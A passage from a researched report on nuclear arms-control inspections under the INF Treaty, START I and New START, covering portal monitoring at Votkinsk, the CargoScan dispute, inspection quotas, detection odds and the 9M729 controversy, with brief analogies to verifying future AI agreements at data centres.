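A permanent team needed far more support than a visiting one. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten cargo planes of furnishings and equipment to Izhevsk, the nearest large city to Votkinsk. Soviet builders put up three dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna. Most of the Americans on site worked for a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, which sent 23 people, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and chefs. A few military officers led the team and dealt with the Soviet officials.

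Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, described the routine in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Every member of the team, whatever their main job, worked several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, monitoring the traffic. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave the compound, and the hosts often refused. Escorts went with them on any trip outside.

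In Utah, the Soviet inspectors chose a site in the suburb of West Jordan, where the United States built them a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The treaty made the inspecting side pay for its own housing, so the United States billed the Soviet Union. The inspectors could not make private home visits, but they spoke to local clubs and were keen on sports events.

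Each side took into account how its own inspectors were being treated when it dealt with the other's, which gave both a practical reason to treat inspectors well, even though Magna presented much less of a verification problem. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their inspectors at Magna, and the American commanders flew to Utah to see the conditions for themselves.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

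The American imaging machine, CargoScan, was an X-ray system big enough for a rail car. A cable pulled the car slowly past a fixed beam, and inspectors used the image to measure the missile's second stage. One pixel covered 7.2 millimetres along the length of the car, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages came to about 28 pixels (200 ÷ 7.2), easily enough to tell them apart.

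The Soviet side worried that CargoScan might reveal too much. The rules allowed inspectors to use it to view only a "slice" of the missile, but a powerful enough X-ray could have revealed details of the SS-25's motor, even the composition of its fuel. Soviet officials asked for extensive test results and documents, and American officials privately called the requests reasonable. Under the 1989 memorandum, the host could examine all monitoring equipment before installation, and could refuse equipment or have it removed if it could do more than the treaty required.

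The treaty gave the host six months to make a permanent monitoring system possible, and Senator Jesse Helms, a critic of arms control, complained that CargoScan should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. The machine did not exist when the treaty was signed, and building it cost between $6 million and $14 million. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it was the only part of the verification programme behind schedule, and opponents of the treaty used the delay as evidence that peace could not be verified.

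Technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and American experts declared the system ready. In late February Soviet officials raised new objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and radiation safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, answered each objection by citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but the Soviets did not accept his answers.

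On 1 March a rail car carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson's team measured it by hand, and he asked for a scan. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready for use. Both sides then agreed to put the car in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed the problem.

It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced they were taking it away. Peterson protested that they had denied the United States its right to an image. He had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened under the eight-a-year rule, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day. Inspectors examined their rail cars by hand, but CargoScan did not image either one.

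James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to the Soviet Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments sent experts, who spent five days at Votkinsk with the American commander and Soviet defence-industry officials. They agreed on technical and procedural changes that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do everything the memorandum allowed. It was scanning rail cars by the end of March.

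For roughly the first 20 months, the Americans monitored Votkinsk without the machine they considered essential. They could check exteriors and open up to eight canisters a year. The right to open canisters gave them a second way to identify the missile in the first rail car. For the other two cars, the official history mentions only the manual inspection, which could not have measured a second stage inside a closed canister.

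The dispute also shows that the people at the gate could settle little on their own. Both commanders could cite a detailed text signed only ten weeks earlier, but they still needed their governments to intervene. It helped that the disagreement was about the use of one machine. Neither side expelled the other's inspectors, and monitoring continued at both plants.

### How the monitoring could have ended early

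Paragraph 6 also allowed portal monitoring to end before the thirteen years were up. If, after the treaty's second year, neither side assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for 12 consecutive months, both lost the right to monitor the other's plant. If the 12 months are counted from the end of the second year, monitoring could have ended in June 1991 at the earliest, when the deadline for destroying the missiles passed.

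The Soviet Union could therefore have sent the American inspectors home by halting SS-25 assembly for a year, but it would also have lost its own access to Magna. If either side later started assembling such missiles again, the right to inspect would return, and the host would have six months to let the inspectors set up a permanent system.

This was a sensible way to end an intrusive arrangement. Inspectors were at Votkinsk because a permitted missile looked like a banned one. If the plant stopped making the permitted missile, any similar canister leaving it would be suspicious. The inspectors would also have been at the gate during the 12 months to see whether missiles were still coming out. After they left, the inspecting side would have depended mainly on satellites and other intelligence to notice if production restarted.

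The clause never took effect, and the monitoring ran for its full term. The negotiators had fixed the time limit in 1987, so the right to monitor expired after thirteen years regardless of what Votkinsk was making or whether the two missiles could still be confused.

A drafter could copy both parts, placing permanent inspectors only where permitted and prohibited activity look alike and removing them early if the permitted activity stops. Watching the gates would not be enough at a data centre, because a finished model can be sent out over a network, while an SS-20 had to leave by rail. Magna was an exception to the pattern. The United States assembled no missile there that resembled a banned one, but offered access to the plant in return for access to Votkinsk.

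### Closing the posts in 2001

The treaty fixed when the continuous monitoring would end but left the practical arrangements open. The United States and the four successor states settled these on 14 December 2000, when they signed an agreement amending the 1989 memorandum. The agreement set out principles and procedures for completing the monitoring, which would stop at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). The permanent teams needed such procedures because, unlike short-notice teams, which could take their equipment home with them, each had a compound full of equipment in the host country.

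The five governments reached the shutdown agreement during a dispute over compliance. Russia had been complaining in the commission that Hera, an American target missile built from old Minuteman II stages, violated the treaty. The United States rejected the charge, as the Arms Control Association reported, but Russia kept raising it. Neither side delayed the agreement until the dispute was resolved.

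Both posts operated almost to the end of the inspection period. In early May 2001 the two countries were still doing a last full rotation of their 30-person teams, Interfax reported. On 21 May officials from the five countries met in Moscow and signed a declaration in which they predicted that future arms control talks would draw on the experience.

The Russian inspectors were due to leave Magna at the end of the month. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* noted that an American team would stay at Votkinsk, where START I separately allowed it to monitor the plant. START I also allowed Russia to monitor continuously in the United States, but Russia had not used that option.

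## START I: inspections after the reductions, and their end in 2009

START I tied inspections to the life of the treaty and had no separate clause for inspections after the cuts. The INF Treaty had such a clause, with quotas that fell over time and an end date in 2001. Most of the START I inspection rights began within months of the treaty's entry into force on 5 December 1994 and continued until it expired fifteen years later. The reductions took the first seven years, which left eight years of inspections after them.

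On 5 December 2001 both countries announced that they had met the limits. According to NTI's *START I*, Russia declared 1,136 deployed missiles and bombers and 5,518 warheads, against ceilings of 1,600 and 6,000. Both sides kept cutting and were well below the ceilings by 2009. The inspections remained valuable even as the limits became outdated. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set much lower warhead limits but had no verification of its own, so START I still provided the only treaty inspections of either side's strategic forces.

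### Twelve kinds of inspection

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists twelve types of inspection, besides the permanent monitoring of missile plants. The Federation of American Scientists hosts a copy.

| Type | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Check the first declarations | A 120-day period in 1995 |
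| New facility | Check a site declared later | Within 60 days of notification |
| Data update | Recheck the declared numbers | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site visits |
| Suspect-site | Look for secret assembly of mobile missiles at listed plants | Counted in the same 15 |
| Re-entry vehicle | Check the number of warheads on one missile | 10 a year |
| Post-dispersal | Account for mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
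| Conversion or elimination | Confirm that weapons were destroyed or converted | No yearly quota |
| Close-out | Confirm that a facility was eliminated | One per facility, within 60 days |
| Formerly declared facility | Check that it is still out of use | 3 a year |
| Exhibitions (three types) | Show the features of missiles and bombers | Mostly in the first months |

The three yearly quotas add up to 28 inspections (15 + 10 + 3). Unlike the INF quota, this number did not fall after the reductions. In the eight years from December 2001, each side could therefore make up to 224 quota inspections, compared with 125 in the ten years after the INF eliminations.

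In the first seven years of START I, the United States made 335 inspections of all types and Russia made 243. In November 2009 Senator Richard Lugar spoke of 600 START inspections. He presumably meant American ones, because the two sides together had already made 578 by 2001. If so, the United States made about 265 more in the last eight years, or about 33 a year. That is above the annual quota of 28, but several types of inspection did not count towards it.

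Most teams could have up to ten inspectors, but a team watching an elimination could have up to 20 and a monitoring team at a plant up to 30. Each side kept a list of up to 400 approved inspectors and a separate list of up to 300 monitors. The host could reject a proposed inspector only if that person was under indictment there, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled before. It could reject a proposed monitor for any reason. Monitors worried the host's counter-intelligence services more because they stayed longer and moved about more freely.

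Negotiators based the timetable for short-notice visits on the INF model but made some changes after their experience with that treaty. A START team could withhold the type of inspection as well as the name of the site until after it had landed. It could also go on to a second site served by the same point of entry, which an INF quota team could not do. This saved effort, because much of the work of an inspection went into getting a team into the country. The host still learned the name of the second site only at short notice.

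The host could sometimes put off a visit. It could temporarily exempt an air base from data update inspections if it explained why. The United States had insisted on this because it also used its heavy bombers in conventional wars, as it had in the Gulf in 1991, and did not want inspectors interrupting the preparations. Either side could also suspend inspections during an "operational dispersal", when a country moves its missiles out of their bases in a crisis. Monitoring at missile plants had to continue even then, because a break would have made it harder to know how many spare mobile missiles the other side had.

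Inspectors had the right to visit only listed sites, and both sides had agreed even the list of "suspect sites". If one side detected suspicious activity somewhere else, it could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START I's standing committee, where the two sides might arrange a special visit.

### Closing a facility and returning to it

The START I inspection rights closest to an inspection tail covered facilities that a country had closed. The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out the sequence.

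The owner first notified the other side that it had eliminated a facility, meaning in essence that no strategic weapons or support equipment remained there. The other side then had 60 days to make a single close-out inspection of that facility. It gave at least 72 hours' notice and named the site in advance, and the host had 48 hours after the inspectors arrived to take them there. Surprise mattered little at this stage because the owner had already announced that the site was empty. The inspectors could search the whole site, with the same time limit as on an INF visit.

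No other inspection of the facility could take place until the close-out inspection ended or the 60 days passed. The inspecting side could shorten this gap by sending its team early. If it sent nobody, it lost the close-out inspection but kept the right to visit later.

The site then became a *formerly declared facility*. Each side could make three inspections of such facilities a year, with no more than two at the same one. A team that saw something odd could therefore return once that year, but only on a separate trip, because no team could choose the same site twice during one stay.

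These return visits were short-notice inspections. The host learned only after the inspectors had landed whether they were going to a working submarine base or an abandoned storage depot. As under the INF Treaty, the host then had an hour to stop anything big enough to hold a treaty item from leaving the site.

Once there, the inspectors could search the whole site. They looked for complete missiles, first stages, mobile launchers, support equipment and the rocket motors of mobile missiles. A container was big enough to be of interest if each of its dimensions was at least 97 per cent of the same dimension of one of these items. The Soviet side had agreed to the search for rocket motors but, for political reasons, would not have this written in the treaty. The text refers instead to an "agreed percentage" of the length of a missile's first stage, without giving the figure.

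Closed bomber bases were an exception. Under the protocol, air bases, and storage and training sites for heavy bombers, were subject to close-out inspections but not to later visits as formerly declared facilities. The US government's analysis wrongly describes the lists of sites for the two kinds of inspection as the same. The negotiators may have thought that satellites would detect bombers returning to an old runway.

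The INF Treaty also required the owner to destroy the support structures at a base before declaring it eliminated. Under START I, a facility could count as eliminated once the weapons and their equipment had been removed, even if usable buildings remained. A closed data centre would resemble such a START I facility if its owner removed the AI chips but kept the building, power supply and cooling.

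START I nevertheless set aside only three of its 28 yearly visits for closed sites, or 24 in the eight years after the reductions. The INF Treaty had a single quota for active and former bases, and after 1991 inspectors could use all of it at sites that no longer held any banned missiles. Under START I the main risk was at working bases, where a country could exceed its limits without reopening a closed site. But the separate quota meant that visits to closed sites never reduced the number allowed at working ones.

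This access ended when the treaty expired, so its length depended on when the owner closed the site. Inspectors could return to a facility eliminated in 1996 for about thirteen years, but to one eliminated at the end of 2008 for less than a year. An agreement meant to guarantee a certain number of years of access would have to count them from the closing of each site. Otherwise a state could shorten inspectors' access to its most sensitive sites by closing them last.

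### The end of monitoring at Votkinsk

The parties could extend START I for five years at a time if all of them agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* notes that they had to meet at least a year before the expiry date to consider an extension. The United States and Russia decided against one because they were already negotiating a replacement. Every inspection right would therefore end in December 2009 unless they agreed on something else first.

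American monitors had been at the Votkinsk missile plant since 1988, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I. By 2009 the arrangement was one-sided, because the United States had stopped producing its Peacekeeper missile in Utah in April 2000, which left Russia with no American plant to monitor.

Russia wanted the American inspectors out of the missile factory at Votkinsk. A Brookings Institution commentary of 7 December 2009 listed Votkinsk among the hard questions in the talks on the new treaty, which suggests that American negotiators had at least argued for keeping some presence there. The inspectors mattered because mobile missiles are hard to count once they leave the factory.

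American decisions also played a part in the end of the monitoring. Officials told The Washington Times (2009) in early December that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an agreement that would let the monitors stay. Democrats said the Obama administration was "stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made with Moscow in late 2008. Paula DeSutter, who had been in charge of verification at the State Department under Bush, denied that there had been a deal. The proposal she sent the Russians in November 2008 left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not plan to limit missiles and bombers and so did not need to count every missile Russia made. The Obama team did want to limit them, and DeSutter thought it should have kept the monitors.

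Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a group that supports such treaties, replied that the new administration could not have renegotiated. If DeSutter was right that nothing had been agreed, the Obama team was free to ask, but it would have been asking Russia to accept something the previous American government had already offered to give up.

American officials also disagreed with Republicans in Congress about how much the loss mattered. A Republican Senate aide warned that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles without Washington knowing. An administration official said the United States had "a pretty good idea" of where the Russian missile programme was heading. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I for the United States, was also fairly relaxed. He said that the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared large hidden stocks of spare missiles and launchers, and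 that this fear had proved unfounded.

### Leaving the site and settling the bills

Representatives of the two countries signed the terms for the monitoring team's departure in Geneva on 20 October 2009. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) reproduces the text from a leaked American diplomatic cable. By the date the treaty expired, the team had to hand over its last monthly report, stop work and leave Russia. It also had to remove its equipment or transfer it to the Russians.

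The Americans had to return five buildings fit for further use: the headquarters, which they called the Roosevelt Building, a warehouse, and the Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln buildings, where they lived and worked. Equipment that both sides had kept under joint lock would go back to the United States unless the team leader and the Russian escort agreed otherwise. Russian experts could examine everything else the Americans took away. Lorries carrying the equipment west also had to leave Belarus by the expiry date. Russia could not tax the property the Americans left behind.

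Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also parties to START I and had not yet consented, so the United States and Russia agreed to observe the terms temporarily from the day of signature. They had only about six weeks left, and waiting for the other three governments could have made the agreement useless.

The agreement was part of START I's inspection protocol and would lapse with the treaty, when some of the bills would still be unpaid. The two governments dealt with this in two separate exchanges of letters, which would take effect when the treaty expired and stay in force until they had settled all the accounts. One exchange covered Votkinsk and the other covered START I as a whole, including refunds that the United States owed for inspection costs in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

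In letters that both sides signed before the treaty expired, the governments created obligations that began on the day it ended. These obligations covered debts, not inspectors' access, and would end once the debts were paid. A right to continue inspections would have needed an end date, new rules for the visits and, above all, a willing host.

### Lugar's bill

The same protocol gave inspectors much of the legal protection that diplomats have. The host could not arrest or prosecute them, and their papers and aircraft were off limits. The protection covered their whole stay, and for anything they had done as part of their official work, it continued after they went home. Inspectors collect facts about another country's nuclear forces, which without such protection could look much like espionage.

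Even if Washington and Moscow had wanted to continue the visits informally, Russian inspectors arriving after the treaty expired would no longer have had this status. On 4 November 2009 Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill to deal with the problem. He told the Senate the next day that it would let the president extend the old privileges and immunities to Russian inspection teams on a reciprocal basis (Lugar 2009, *START Treaty Inspections Legislation*).

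In a newspaper article a few days later, Lugar (2009) called the bill no substitute for a treaty and stressed that it would not require the administration to admit Russian teams if Moscow did not admit American ones. The bill would expire in mid-2010, or earlier if a new treaty came into force. Lugar described it as a power the president could choose to use, whereas the Washington Times (2009) reported that it would have obliged the White House to negotiate the continuation of some verification measures.

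In any case, Congress could by law protect Russian inspectors in the United States, but it could not make Russia admit American inspectors or protect them, so Russia would have had to act as well.

The administration said it did not need the legislation because the executive branch was preparing its own transition document. John Kerry reported the bill from the Foreign Relations Committee without changes on 20 November, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. LegiScan's *START I Treaty Inspections and Monitoring Protocol Continuation Act of 2009* lists the bill as dead from that point.

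### The fourteen-month gap

American and Russian negotiators tried for weeks to complete the transition document, a legally binding "bridging mechanism" that would have kept some verification in force until a new treaty replaced START I. They never completed it, and START I expired at midnight on 4 December 2009, which some sources date as 4 December and others as 5 December. The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended with the treaty.

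The two governments promised to keep working together "in the spirit" of START I. American officials acknowledged that this did not make the treaty binding and that some verification procedures would stop. A Republican aide asked why the Obama administration had not started on the bridging mechanism earlier. Kimball blamed the Bush administration, saying it should have begun the negotiations before leaving office.

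When START I expired in 2009, its limits ended along with its inspections. The commander of Russia's missile forces had already said that Russia would begin deploying a new missile, the RS-24, once the treaty expired. The INF Treaty's ban, by contrast, had remained in force after its inspections ended.

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the replacement for START I, in Prague on 8 April 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017), the US Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, after more than 20 hearings. Both houses of the Russian parliament approved it in late January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February.

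Neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces for fourteen months. Finishing the negotiations took only the first four. The other ten passed between signature and entry into force, while the two legislatures considered the text. Lugar's bill would have expired about seven months before the gap ended. Anyone drafting an interim arrangement between two agreements would do better to tie its end to the new agreement's entry into force than to choose a date on the assumption that ratification will be quick.

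### Inspections under New START

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten fewer than START I. NTI's *New START Treaty* explains that up to ten of these could be *Type One* inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were *Type Two* inspections, at places with only non-deployed weapons. Article XI of the treaty kept the right to visit formerly declared facilities, but these visits now counted towards the eight Type Two inspections instead of having their own quota.

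| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | December 1994 to December 2009 | February 2011 to February 2026 |
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites for American inspectors to cover | 70, in four countries | 35, in Russia |
| Visits to formerly declared facilities | 3 a year, separate quota | Within the Type Two quota |
| Permanent monitoring of a missile plant | Yes, at Votkinsk | None |

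Supporters of the treaty argued that the lower number was not really a reduction. On a Type One visit, inspectors could check the declared data and count the warheads on a missile, for which START I had required two separate inspections. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) therefore counted each of the ten as two and arrived at the old total:

10 × 2 + 8 = 28.

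Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. That holds if each Type One inspection counts twice, which gives 0.8 inspections per site (28 ÷ 35), compared with 0.4 under START I (28 ÷ 70). If every visit counts once, the new figure is only about 0.5 (18 ÷ 35). Combining two tasks in one visit gave inspectors more information from each trip but did not make their visits more frequent, and the number of separate visits determines how often a host has to expect one.

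Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left a production plant, and each missile carried a unique identifier that inspectors could use to track it. But Russia did not have to readmit the monitors at Votkinsk, so American inspectors could no longer check at the plant gate whether the notices were complete.

New START's original term was ten years. In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended it by five years, to 5 February 2026. Russia suspended inspections in August 2022, so the right to inspect could not be used for the rest of that period. The right ended when the treaty expired without renewal. As of December 2026, no agreement appears to let either country inspect the other's strategic nuclear forces, whether at working bases or at closed ones.

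## What the inspections could detect, and what happened after they stopped

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* found no record of a major problem in thirteen years of short-notice visits. That could mean both sides complied, or that the inspectors went to the wrong places. A clean record is stronger evidence of compliance when the visits were more likely to detect a violation.

### The chance of visiting the right site

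Suppose a country has N declared sites and is breaking the treaty at K of them. Each year inspectors choose q different sites by lot. C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q sites out of N. The inspectors miss every violation if all their visits fall among the N − K clean sites, so the chance of visiting at least one violating site is

1 − C(N − K, q) / C(N, q).

Inspectors can also visit the right site and notice nothing. To allow for this, the result has to be multiplied by d, the chance that a visit to a violating site reveals the violation. (With several violating sites this slightly understates the total, because a team that is fooled at one may succeed at another.)

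When only one site is in violation, the formula reduces to q/N. Richter counts 133 Soviet sites in the treaty's original data. The chance of a visit to any one of them was therefore 15/133, or about 11 per cent, in a year with 15 visits, and 10/133, or 7.5 per cent, in a year with ten. The ten years after the last missile was destroyed had five years of each kind, which gives

1 − (118/133)^5 × (123/133)^5 ≈ 0.63.

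| Sites in violation | Year with 15 visits | Year with 10 visits | Ten years, 1991 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 7.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 21% | 15% | 86% |
| 5 | 46% | 33% | 99% |

These figures assume that a visit always reveals the violation and that the violation lasts for the whole period. If a visit had only an even chance of revealing it, the chance of detecting it at a single site would fall to 5.6 per cent in a 15-visit year and to about 38 per cent over the ten years. A violation that lasted for just one of the later years would have had at most a 7.5 per cent chance of a visit. An update in July 1988 cut the Soviet total to 130 sites, because some of the listed sites shared a location, but this changes the results by only a fraction of a percentage point.

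A clean inspection record is therefore weak evidence about any one site, because each site had more than a one-in-three chance of going unvisited for a decade. It is much stronger evidence that no sizeable force was hidden across several sites. The SS-20 base at Postavy, in Belarus, held nine missiles in 1987, so 45 missiles would have filled five such bases. Random visits over ten years would almost certainly have reached at least one of the five.

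The same quota covered a larger share of the American sites, since there were only 31. If the Soviet Union and its successors had used every visit, a given American site would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of being visited over the ten years. They appear not to have used them all.

### Choosing sites and keeping the choice secret

Inspectors did not choose sites at random. They could, for example, have worked through the list, using the 125 visits available after May 1991 to see 125 of the 133 sites once each. That would have raised the chance of a given site being visited at least once from 63 to 94 per cent. But the host would soon have noticed the pattern, and could then have safely hidden missiles at any site the inspectors had already seen.

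Intelligence helps more. If satellite photographs showed unusual traffic at ten old bases, inspectors with a quota of ten visits a year could go to all of them. If a violating site was among the ten, the chance of visiting it would rise from 7.5 per cent to 100 per cent. But if the suspicion was wrong, the inspectors would use up the year's quota without visiting the violating site.

Inspectors seem to have chosen their targets. Richter says that American teams were particularly interested in the former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, a permitted missile. He also cites the German verification agency, which recorded 74 inspections at the 12 INF sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998. Most of these took place before June 1991, while the sites were still closing. Eleven of the 12 were later converted to civilian use, and inspectors had less reason to return. The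 chance of a visit in a given year was therefore probably above 11 per cent for a converted base in Russia and below that for a former base in civilian use.

A cheating host can learn from this too. If inspectors always visit the most suspicious sites, the host can safely cheat at the least suspicious ones. Keeping some visits random makes sense, so that every site on the list has some chance of being inspected.

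Keeping the target secret until shortly before a visit greatly raised d, the chance that a visit to the right site would succeed, but did not make such a visit more likely. An SS-20 could be driven away, so inspectors who named the site a week ahead would have found an empty shed. Under the INF rules, the host had to stop missiles from leaving within an hour of learning the target. To be safe, a host with five hidden batteries would have had to move all five every time a team announced its arrival, up to 15 times a year, with satellites overhead.

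Quota visits covered only declared sites, so an undeclared site had no chance of receiving one in any year.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The inspectors missed one group of missiles in this way. The SS-23 was a mobile ballistic missile in the treaty's shorter-range class (500 to 1,000 kilometres). The Soviet Union declared 239 and had destroyed them all by the end of 1989. After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that year, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had their own SS-23s.

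The East German army had 24 SS-23 missiles. East Germany also hosted two declared Soviet SS-23 bases, at Weissenfels and Jena-Forst, which together held 53 missiles in November 1987, according to the site list in the Federation of American Scientists' *IV. Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment*. American inspectors could visit both bases, but they had no right to look for the East German army's missiles, because the site list covered only Soviet and American forces.

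Whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty depends on when it handed over the SS-23s and whether it kept any control of them. Article I required each party to eliminate "its" missiles. The United States had insisted on a bilateral agreement that left out allies' weapons, so West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles were also outside the treaty. But both sides had known about the Pershings and argued over them, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised in August 1987 to dismantle them if the superpowers scrapped their own missiles.

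The new governments got rid of the missiles at their own pace. The last East German missiles went in November 1991, the Czech Republic's in 1996, Slovakia's in October 2000 and Bulgaria's in October 2002. INF inspectors verified none of this, and the missiles never appeared in an inspection report. The inspectors' rights had ended more than a year before Bulgaria finished. A type of missile that both superpowers had given up therefore remained in Europe throughout the period of inspections after elimination.

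An AI agreement between two countries could have a similar gap if one of them moved chips to an ally's data centres.

### The 9M729 cruise missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned the 9M729, a new Russian cruise missile, which flies under power like a small aircraft. Russia first tested it about seven years after the inspections stopped. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

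| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Flight tests begin at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration mentions its concerns to Congress |
| May 2013 | American officials first raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia moves the missile to an operational base |
| November 2017 | The United States names the missile |
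| 23 January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's canister |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

For more than three years, the State Department publicly accused Russia in its annual reports of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, but it gave almost no detail and did not name the missile. *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Christopher Ford of the National Security Council named it as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017. Outside experts had guessed at several other missiles, most of which Washington later ruled out.

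Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave the fullest account a year later in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and completed the flight tests by 2015. Russia used an exemption in the treaty for these tests. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, but a country developing a cruise missile for ships or aircraft may want to test it on land first. Article VII allowed this if the launcher was fixed, used only for testing, and looked different from launchers for ground-based weapons.

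Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. The long flights would have been legal for a naval missile, and the short flights for a short-range ground-based missile. Using the same missile for both violated the treaty, because together the two sets of tests gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

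This also helps explain why the accusation took so long. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about a cruise missile programme since 2008 but had no reason to assume that it was illegal. American intelligence established only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Some members of Congress suspected that the administration may also have delayed to keep the issue from disturbing the Senate's debate on New START in 2010.

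### Evidence and denial

The United States gave Russia more information than it gave the public, including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates and history of the tests. It did not release the underlying intelligence to the public, and *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that officials said they wanted to protect their sources and methods. Coats accused Russia of asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation.

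Russia always denied breaking the treaty, but its explanation changed. It did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until the United States named it. Russia then said that the missile was an upgraded version of one for the short-range Iskander-M system and could not reach a banned range. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the earlier, longer flights from the fixed launcher.

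Russia had its own complaints about American target missiles and armed drones, and above all about the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania. The US Navy uses the same type of launcher on ships to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers on land could not fire Tomahawks. Ryan thought that Russia had definitely violated the treaty if the press reports were right, but that the American launchers came so close to a violation that the difference was almost negligible.

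In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. In return, they wanted the United States to show that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. A week later, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists anyway. It said the missile was slightly longer than the 9M728, an older, permitted missile, because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. No officials from NATO countries attended.

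Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, explained the American refusal by saying that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design until it ran out of fuel. Examining a canister cannot establish that distance, and neither can observing a single flight, because the country testing the missile can put in less fuel or turn it round early.

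The American account is more convincing on the public evidence. Two administrations with very different views on arms control reached the same conclusion, and Russia's early silence about the missile is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was a routine upgrade. But no outsider could check the flight data, and the American case rests on official statements about secret intelligence.

President Trump had announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the buildup of intermediate-range missiles by China, which was not a party. In December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. When the 60 days ran out, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.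 By then Russia had deployed several battalions of 9M729 missiles.

### Would longer inspections have caught it?

A modest extension of the inspection period would have made no difference. Five more years would have ended in 2006, before the first test. To cover the whole test programme, inspections would have had to continue for 27 years after the treaty took effect, until 2015, instead of 13.

If the visits had continued at ten a year, the quota would have covered several relevant places on the treaty's list. The site data that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces include the test range at Kapustin Yar and a training centre next to it. They also include the Barrikady plant in Volgograd, which had made SS-20 launchers, and a plant in Sverdlovsk that had worked on an earlier cruise missile, the SSC-X-4.

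If the teams had drawn lots among the 133 sites from 2008 to 2015, the chance of at least one visit to the Kapustin Yar test range would have been

1 − (123/133)^8 ≈ 0.46.

In practice they would not have needed luck. American intelligence was already watching the tests and could have sent a team every year.

The team might have seen nothing, since a host with several hours' warning can postpone a flight. Inspectors also could not enter part of Kapustin Yar, because one of the exempt research launch sites lay about nine kilometres south of the listed test range, judging by the coordinates in the treaty's data. The United States did not publish the locations of the 9M729 tests, so it is unclear whether any took place there.

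Inspectors who found the 9M729 would have had trouble proving a violation. If the host declared that a canister held a permitted missile, they could examine it only from the outside. That had been enough to rule out an SS-20, because the two sides had agreed on measurements to compare. At the former SS-20 launcher factory, inspectors could also recognise a banned launcher partly by its six axles. They would have had no such reference for a new missile on a new launcher. Measuring it might have shown that the 9M729 was a little longer than the 9M728, which Russia later admitted anyway.

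The permanent monitoring would not have helped either, even though American monitors were still living outside the gates of Votkinsk under START I when the 9M729 tests began in 2008. It applied only to plants that assembled ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile. Inspectors could have visited the base to which Russia moved the missile in 2016 only if it was one of the sites declared in 1987.

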